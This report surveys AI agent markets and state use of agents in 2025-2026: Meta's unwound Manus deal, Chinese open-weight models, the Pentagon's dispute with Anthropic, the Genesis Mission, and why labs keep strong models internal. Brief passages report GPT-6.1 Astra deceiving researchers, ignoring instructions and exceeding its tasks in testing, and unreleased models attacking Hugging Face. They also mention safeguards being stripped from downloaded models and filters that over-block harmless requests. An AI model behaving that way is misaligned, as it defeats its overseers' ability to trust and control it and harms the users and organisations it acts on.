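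In July 2025 Manus announced that it had moved from Beijing to Singapore, a popular choice for Chinese startups that want to distance themselves from China (Fortune, 2026). Meta bought the company in December for more than $2 billion and said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

Beijing still claimed authority over Manus after the move. The commerce ministry announced a review on January 8, 2026, and on April 27 the government ordered the companies to undo the deal (Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026)). The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued the order in a single line that cited "laws and regulations" without naming any (Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

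Undoing the purchase was awkward because Meta had already paid many of the investors. According to Barchart, it was unclear whether Meta and Manus legally had to undo it, but they began to separate anyway. Manus's founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data and told its own employees to stop using the agent for work, according to a memo described in *Meta Has Unwinded $2Bn Manus Acquisition* (Ranasinghe, 2026).

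The case makes it riskier for an American company to buy an agent startup with Chinese roots, even one that has moved abroad, but it does much less to keep the technology in China. Meta launched its own personal agent, Muse, about three months after the split.

### American companies that use Chinese models

American companies can still use Chinese models without buying anything, and low cost is the main attraction. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). At one point in mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies.

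The best evidence about particular companies comes from the House committees, which obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on November 20 (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, but neither has paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has also said that its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, which could still be true if the company uses a great deal of AI. DoorDash has deployed 25 families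 of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on one of Moonshot's models. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Customers who thought they were buying an American product had no easy way to know where its model came from.

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes its terms or Beijing restricts exports, which it has reportedly considered. DoorDash told the committees that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

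The security concerns are harder to dismiss. A model could behave badly in rare situations that ordinary tests miss, and an agent with access to company systems could do more damage than a chatbot. The committees also worry about attackers, because anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. They report that the attackers who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But banning American companies from using DeepSeek's models would not stop attackers from downloading them.

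The chairs want the government to bar contractors from using Chinese models on federal work, and to keep the models away from the riskier parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product for buyers. That would address the problem with Composer 2 directly, at much lower cost than a ban. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but the point about cost is hard to dispute, since the committees themselves found that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

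### Mistral and Reflection AI

Four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese in August 2026, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2026). Even large European companies such as Siemens have been experimenting with them.

Europe's main alternative is Mistral, a French company founded in 2023. In December 2025 it released Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters, along with an agent called Vibe that runs in the terminal. Like Moonshot, it attached a condition to the weights. Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a commercial licence. A 24-billion-parameter version has no such limit and can run on a single powerful desktop computer. Mistral's models are much smaller than Kimi K3, but some European customers would accept a weaker model to avoid depending on American or Chinese suppliers.

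Reflection AI is an American startup founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers. It began with a coding agent called Asimov, and in October 2025 it raised $2 billion to build open-weight models that could compete with the best closed ones. It planned to publish its weights but keep its training data and methods private, and to earn money from large companies and governments. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2 billion on compute and infrastructure about every three weeks.

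An American developer of open models would face the same problem as Zhipu, since other companies could sell access to its model for less. It would need customers who pay for something besides access, or a backer that profits from wider use. Nvidia, which led Reflection's $2 billion round, is a natural backer because it can sell chips to whichever company hosts the model.

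## The state bodies that build or buy agents

Governments want agents for much the same work that companies do, and some also want them for war and espionage. A government can buy access to a company's agent, pay others to develop one, build one with its own staff, or test what other people's agents can do. Many government bodies do more than one of these things.

A few programmers can build an agent by connecting a company's model to government files and tools. Training a model as good as the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google takes billions of dollars' worth of compute and some of the world's most sought-after researchers. Governments build a good many agents on companies' models, but there is no public evidence that any government has trained a model of that quality itself.

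### The Pentagon as a buyer

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, mostly buys agents. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop agentic workflows for combat, intelligence and office work. Each contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not guarantee that sum. Anthropic now earns nearly that much in a day, so the Pentagon has little influence over these companies as a customer.

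The Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy on January 9 that set up seven projects, two of them explicitly about agents. Enterprise Agents covers office work. Agent Network covers everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and CDAO runs it with several regional commands, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Under the strategy, CDAO must also get the newest commercial models to the military within 30 days of public release. The department accepts more risk in return for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

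Most staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026. That was more than 13 months after OpenAI and xAI won their contracts, which suggests that the 30-day target will be hard to meet.

James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's three million staff had used the site, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, another official put the number of users in a single week at more than 2 million (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A weekly count cannot exceed the total number of people who have ever used the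 site, so either one number was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

The number of agents is even harder to interpret. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from May 2026, puts the number at hundreds of thousands in five months. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said "I can't build agents", explaining that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. Many of the agents in the official count are probably just saved instructions for a chatbot.

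The same official pays for Claude at home and claims to finish work there in 20 minutes that takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. The complaint about missing connections is better evidence, because an agent needs access to the relevant files to do the work.

Some military units want to go further. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force in the Army's cyber command has "mapped out" a complete network defence team of agents, with roles such as network analyst. This plan does not show that the command relies on such a team.

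### The dispute with Anthropic

Because the Pentagon buys its models, it has to deal with their makers' terms. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Under the January strategy, officials had to add "any lawful use" language to every AI contract within 180 days, which conflicted with both limits.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on a later court opinion, gives this sequence of events. On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

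The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its software, and that commanders cannot depend on a tool whose maker might object to a mission. Anthropic replied that current models are too unreliable to choose targets alone, and that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do with data that is already legal to collect. Both sides have a point, but neither argument explains why refusing a contract term should make a company's product a security risk, when the Pentagon could have bought from another company.

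On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the wider campaign against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the ban, and one of the three judges dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

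On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

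The dispute also tested how easily a government can change suppliers. On September 10, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. He told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake, since any supplier might fall behind. The department now has agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Having more suppliers reduces the Pentagon's dependence on any one company but not on the industry as a whole.

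### DARPA and the intelligence agencies

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds and tests agents. Its AI Cyber Challenge paid teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams credits to use their models, so DARPA got capable agents without paying anyone to train a new model. DARPA's annual budget is a little over $4 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

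The intelligence agencies appear to be mainly buyers as well. In 2024 Microsoft gave them a version of GPT-4 on a top-secret network with no connection to the internet. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models made only for American national security customers. Mazol says the Pentagon plans to put frontier models on JWICS, the agencies' shared top-secret network, and into special access programmes, whose existence can be secret.

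Very little is public about what these agencies build for themselves. For fiscal 2026, the government requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence and $33.6 billion for military intelligence, and it publishes almost no breakdown of either total. A $5 billion project would be about 4% of the combined sum.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department comes closest to building agents itself. It runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In November 2025 President Trump ordered it to create the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order, summarised in Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*, calls for a secure computing platform that can train foundation models and deploy autonomous agents. An agent might, for example, propose a new alloy, simulate it, and use the result to choose the next one.

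According to Myshatyn's slides, *Genesis Mission* (2026), the laboratories are responsible for delivering "AI models, agents, and tools". The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) describes a consortium with teams working on agents, multimodal reasoning, safety, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is the same feedback loop that companies hope will give them a lasting lead. But a team's name reveals little about its budget or ambitions, and a laboratory could use the term for something as modest as a model that tunes its own settings.

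The first Genesis Mission awards, worth over $320 million, came in December 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). In July 2026 the White House extended the programme to more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, reports that the Energy Department made 278 awards worth up to $5 billion in total. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four.

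That is at most $18 million per project on average. OpenAI expects to spend about two and a half times that on compute every eight hours this year. Genesis could fund many useful scientific models, including small specialised ones that companies would not bother to make, but its money is spread much too thinly to fund a rival to GPT-6 Astra.

Not all of the money is new. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, which predates the July awards, most of the early funding came from the department's regular budget. Much of it came from the department's Office of Science, which has about $8 billion a year. Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress quoted by AIP, pointed out that the administration had proposed cutting that office by 7% and had fired scientists. Foreign partners may also contribute. GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI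 Mission* mentions a $1 billion partnership with Japan in June.

The laboratories turn to companies for general-purpose models. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the mission's partners. Los Alamos installed one of OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer in 2025 and then moved the machine to a classified network. It chose a commercial model even though a nuclear weapons laboratory is the kind of American institution most likely to have the secrecy and computers to use its own.

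### The Pentagon's plan for its own computers

The strongest sign that the United States might want to train large models itself is the Department of War's request for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The money would replace scattered groups of chips with large computing centres, many of them government-owned, and would support "a strategic training core". Another $500 million would go to the projects in the January strategy, and $2.4 billion to "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified.

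Two smaller figures in the press seem to be parts of the same plan. DefenseScoop describes a $29.5 billion request for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and secure data centres, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a $4.2 billion request for a procurement line that had no funding in earlier years. The descriptions overlap so much that adding these sums to the $46 billion would probably double-count money.

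The $46 billion request is large even by the industry's standards, but it pays for equipment that would last several years. Spread over five years, it comes to about $9 billion a year before electricity and staff, less than a fifth of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. The Pentagon would also use much of the new equipment to run models at bases and regional commands, which would leave less for training.

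Congress may never provide the $46 billion, all of which depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In June, senators who control spending doubted that such a bill would pass (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The Senate's alternative moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, but its priorities are missile defence, drones and munitions.

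The Pentagon is short of compute to run the models it buys. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told the September conference, "We don't have the capacity." He wants staff to use smaller models where those are good enough.

### China's targets, laboratories and procurement records

China's central government sets targets for agents and leaves companies to build most of them. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan. It calls for new smart devices, agents and similar products to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

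The plan does not define the rate. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37% of the population. The 2027 target looks achievable if opening a chatbot or owning a phone with an AI assistant counts as use, but it is far away if 70% of people or firms have to give agents real work. Officials will have a strong incentive to choose the easier measure. The target can still influence behaviour, because local officials in China compete to show progress on national plans. Shenzhen's Futian district had already introduced 70 "AI employees" built on DeepSeek's model in February 2025.

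The state also funds the industry. A national AI fund started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (a little over $8 billion). That spring, funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu. These investments give the state influence over companies without making it responsible for building their models.

Several state-backed laboratories train models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Their work is serious but doesn't put them ahead of the companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory, one of China's best-known public AI laboratories, released a scientific model called Intern-S1, which it built by further training one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

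Procurement records give a partial view of the military. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies won many of them, but so did universities and younger private firms. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Qwen.

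These records are evidence that Chinese military units want to use commercial models, much as American ones do. They are weak evidence of which systems those units have working, since a tender describes what a buyer hopes to get. They also do not establish that DeepSeek helps the military, because anyone can download its models. The most sensitive contracts never appear in public notices, so the records cover ordinary military offices better than secret programmes.

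### The Gulf, Britain and other governments

Other governments have less money, fewer chips or both. The table gives figures from their announcements, except for Japan's, which comes from press reports.

| Government | Programme | Main role | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi's digital strategy, 2025–2027 | Buyer | 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 | Tester | About £66 million a year |
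| European Union | AI gigafactories, announced in February 2025 | Funder | €20 billion planned |
| South Korea | Sovereign foundation models, from 2025 | Funder and tester | About 530 billion won ($380 million) |
| Japan | Domestic foundation model, from 2026 | Funder | About 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) over five years |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, from March 2024 | Funder | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years |

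The Gulf states stand out for investing in the leading AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. Humain also sells Humain One, software that lets office workers give spoken orders to agents instead of opening separate programs. A small shareholder profits if a lab succeeds but has no right to the lab's best model. Gulf governments also need American permission to import advanced chips, which limits how independent their own models could become.

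Abu Dhabi has made agents an explicit aim of its strategy to run an "AI-native" government by 2027. In October 2025 it added an agent to its public services app that can renew licences and pay recurring bills without a new request each time. These tasks are a sensible place to start because the rules are clear and the government already has the records.

Britain has similar plans. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an agent for its GOV.UK website, beginning with advice for people looking for work. The following month the Pentagon was threatening to ban the same company. Britain is better known for testing models. Its AI Security Institute studies the most capable ones, often with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two tested Kimi K3 together in July. Testing is much cheaper than building. The institute's annual budget would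 pay for less than a day of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, yet its work gives Britain some of the best knowledge any government has of what these models can do.

The European, Korean, Japanese and Indian programmes focus mostly on models and computing power, with agents as one of the intended uses. The EU wants each gigafactory to have about 100,000 advanced chips, which European companies and researchers would share. Korea chose five teams in August 2025 for a contest in which judges drop the weakest at each stage. The target is 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 the judges removed Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Korea has therefore made independence a condition of funding, even where reusing a free component would have been cheaper.

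India's programme lent the startup Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for about six months, enough to match the computation used to train a leading model released about three years earlier. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that in practice, so Sarvam could have used about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 to train. With better methods, the same computation now produces a much better model than GPT-4, but the leading companies have those methods too.

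### Whether any government trains a frontier agent

Public bodies probably came closest to matching the leading companies' models in September 2023, when the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by Abu Dhabi's government, released Falcon 180B. It was then among the best open-weight models in the world. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per parameter per token, a common estimate, its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. GPT-4 had used five to six times as many.

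Two years later, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The same formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations for its training. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released two months earlier, is about 5 × 10^26, or 80 times as many. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Swiss wanted an open and legally clean model more than a record-breaking one, but it illustrates how quickly companies' budgets grew beyond what public research bodies normally spend.

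Computation for a first round of training is also only part of an agent's cost. Companies improve their agents with enormous numbers of practice tasks and learn from customers who use them all day. The Pentagon's experience suggests that governments find it hard to keep up. Mazol said that before GenAI.mil, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, through "homebrew, bespoke models" from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory. The department dropped this approach for commercial models, and use grew about twentyfold.

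The US government could still build a frontier model if it decided to. In October 2025, the Energy Department and Nvidia announced Solstice, a supercomputer planned to have 100,000 Blackwell chips. With each chip rated at 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and running at the same 40% efficiency, Solstice could do about 7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, somewhat more than Grok 4 needed. The government would also have to hire researchers whom companies can pay many times a government salary, and give them a machine that thousands of other scientists want to use.

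### The evidence for and against a secret project

A government might have done all this in secret, and the public record contains a few hints. The Pentagon's AI strategy has classified annexes, and the budget request includes the $2.4 billion whose purpose is classified. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. States have also kept technical breakthroughs secret for long periods before. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the government did not admit it until 1997.

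However, a frontier model needs a great deal of hardware, whereas GCHQ's discovery needed only a few mathematicians. If the Pentagon spent the entire $2.4 billion on chips, it would get 48,000 at $50,000 each, including buildings and networking. They could do about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is less than Grok 4 used in 2025, and there would be no money left for staff, data or running the finished model. The $2.4 billion is also part of the package that Rogers says will not pass. A larger project could draw on the intelligence budget, but it would have to obtain scarce chips, use as much electricity as a small city, and persuade well-known researchers to disappear from public view.

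The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that it has no model better than the commercial ones. It wants commercial models within 30 days of release, went to court to defend its ban on a supplier, and took more than six months to move its classified work away from that supplier. Another agency could still have a better model and hide it from most of the Pentagon. But that agency would have to keep the model from nearly everyone who could use it, and much of an agent's value comes from wide use.

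China's government would face the same problems with fewer chips. A secret frontier project there would take hardware from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other companies the state is counting on to compete with the United States. So it is quite unlikely that either government has a secret model well ahead of the best companies' models, though the evidence is indirect and outsiders could not check this conclusion.

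Smaller secrets are much more plausible. An agency could take a company's model or a downloaded one, train it further on intercepted messages or hacking techniques, and connect it to secret tools. The result could be the best agent in the world at one narrow task. Claude Gov is a public example of a company making models that only the state can use, and other companies may have similar unannounced arrangements. A government could also gain a lead without any training by asking a company for use of a model before it goes on sale.

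Open sources could not reveal most of this. Contract notices give a maximum value and a vague purpose, but not which version of a model an agency runs or what it is allowed to do. Satellite images and electricity records might expose a hidden data centre the size of Solstice. But a few racks of chips are enough to run a specialised copy of an open-weight model, and those records would not expose a few more racks in a secure building that already has thousands.

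## Why the strongest agents are kept private

Companies keep strong agents secret too, usually for weeks or months before they sell them. Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that its staff were using a model more capable than any it sold. A developer has good reasons to wait before releasing such a model, but it also needs the money it makes by selling models.

### From training to release

A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. It tests the promising ones, and its staff may start using one while training continues. The stages in the table therefore overlap, and a model can stop at any of them.

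| Stage | Who can use the model | What outsiders can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | A few people on the training team | Almost nothing, apart from leaks |
| Research use | Researchers working on the next models | A striking result, if the company announces one |
| Wide internal use | Most of the company's technical staff | Hints from employees, and sometimes a risk report |
| Outside testing | A few specialist evaluators | Usually nothing until release |
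| Partner access | Chosen customers and vetted experts | The developer's test results and whatever partners may say |
| General release | Anyone, or anyone who pays | Whatever they can test for themselves |

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The internal version may have fewer safeguards than the one on sale and more access to the company's systems, and staff may use it to help build its successor. It can also do harm outside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026) that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

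Anthropic now has some checks on its internal use of new models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. In November, the company also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one (Parekh, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

The same risk report gave outsiders a rare look at a model it calls Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company had no current plans to release it, according to 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). The report came out in mid-August but covered the period up to July 15, so its information was already a month old.

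Companies also announce impressive results from models that nobody else can use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used on the order of 10,000 agents at once, according to Liberty. These results show what a model can do at its best with an enormous budget, but they show little about how often it fails or what it would cost to use on ordinary work.

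Outside testers learn more, but the public usually has to wait for the system card, a document that developers publish with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British safety organisation. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic before its release. The developer still controls the document. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees.

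The partner stage can last for days or indefinitely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations, with all paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Anthropic instead releases one model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The public therefore has the same model as vetted users but lacks permission to use some of its abilities.

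Some models never go on sale. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, it had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A company could also shelve a model without telling anyone.

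### Reasons to hold a model back

The most obvious benefit of delaying a model's release is a head start, like the one OpenAI's coding team got from using Astra privately. Liberty reports that Codex, running on Astra, also wrote code for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip that ran selected parts of a model 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' code. Releasing a model gives competitors the same help. Meta, for example, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

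Compute is another reason to keep the strongest agents private, because chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a former frontier lab researcher who guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a lab short of chips would have to charge customers a very high price to make selling access worthwhile.

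A private model is also harder to copy, because rivals can't train on answers they never see. The developer can distil the model into a smaller one and sell that, which gives rivals less to learn from. The law offers uncertain protection against copying, and the industry disagrees about whether distillation is wrong. The programmer Simon Willison describes an open letter that defends distillation as a widely used technique, and notes that Anthropic did not sign it.

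Fear of misuse has grown as models have become better at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find new security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended targets without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, so the company had to strengthen its safeguards before selling it. Safeguards can also make models less useful to customers. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests because the company wanted a wide safety margin.

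More than two dozen anonymous sources told Mills that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some people would keep such models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through specialised products. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that same month, so its executives evidently accept more risk than some of their staff would.

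Even a safe model takes a lot of work to release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists some of it in his December 2 essay *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). The developer has to build filters and a user interface, set up secure access through cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but that do nothing to speed up AI research, such as designing slides.

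Patel also expects companies to fear a political reaction. He thinks AI is a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish. If each new model then put more people out of work, a company might prefer to use its best models quietly. But secrecy is also politically risky, since an accident involving a model the public didn't know about could provoke a much harsher response.

### Reasons to release it

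Revenue is the strongest reason to release a model. Anthropic earned about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model raised its sales by 20%, each month of waiting would cost it more than $1.1 billion in revenue.

Investors add to the pressure because labs keep needing more money. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show growing revenue to do it. But investors don't always punish caution. On November 30, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and delaying a future model costs Anthropic less than withholding one it could already sell.

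Recruitment can give companies a reason to keep their strongest agents private or to release them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a specific responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Researchers who value caution may therefore prefer a company that holds dangerous models back, while others want the public to use what they build.

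Leaks make secrets harder to keep, but they usually reveal only that a model exists and roughly what it can do. Labs can also show off a model without releasing it, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when they won attention for mathematical proofs without selling the models that produced them. Labs need revenue from customers, but they don't have to sell their best model to get it.

### What AI researchers expected

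Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether AI companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more complicated answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

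The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Limited compute came up in ten interviews, and copying or distrust of how others would use the technology came up in six. The most common reason for expecting a release was financial pressure, which came up in ten interviews. Possible government intervention came up in seven, and one lab researcher predicted that "the FBI would raid" a company that kept such a model to itself. The value that outside experts could add came up in four. A lab knows much less about medicine or engineering than about AI, so it may earn more by selling its model to people in those fields than by doing their work itself.

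The percentages deserve little weight. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. They found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through other participants, so the sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the true share expecting secrecy could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories, and a single researcher drew up the list of reasons. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. The reasons are more useful than the vote count because readers can check them against what companies do.

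So far, companies have mostly used such models first and sold them later. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public release to reach "High", the level below Critical, on the company's scale for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's staff had already been using it. If the question is read literally, the minority who expected public release now seem closer to right. But the researchers who expected secrecy were right that labs would see an advantage in keeping these models to themselves.

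### Patel's forecast of a widening gap

Patel predicts that labs will hold back more as AI does more of their research. Part of his argument concerns the release lag, the time between when a developer starts using a model widely in-house and when it releases the model to the public. As progress speeds up, the same lag produces a larger capability gap between the best internal and public models. With a three-month lag, the internal model's time horizon would be about 35% longer than the public model's if time horizons double every seven months, and 78% longer if they double every 3.6 months.

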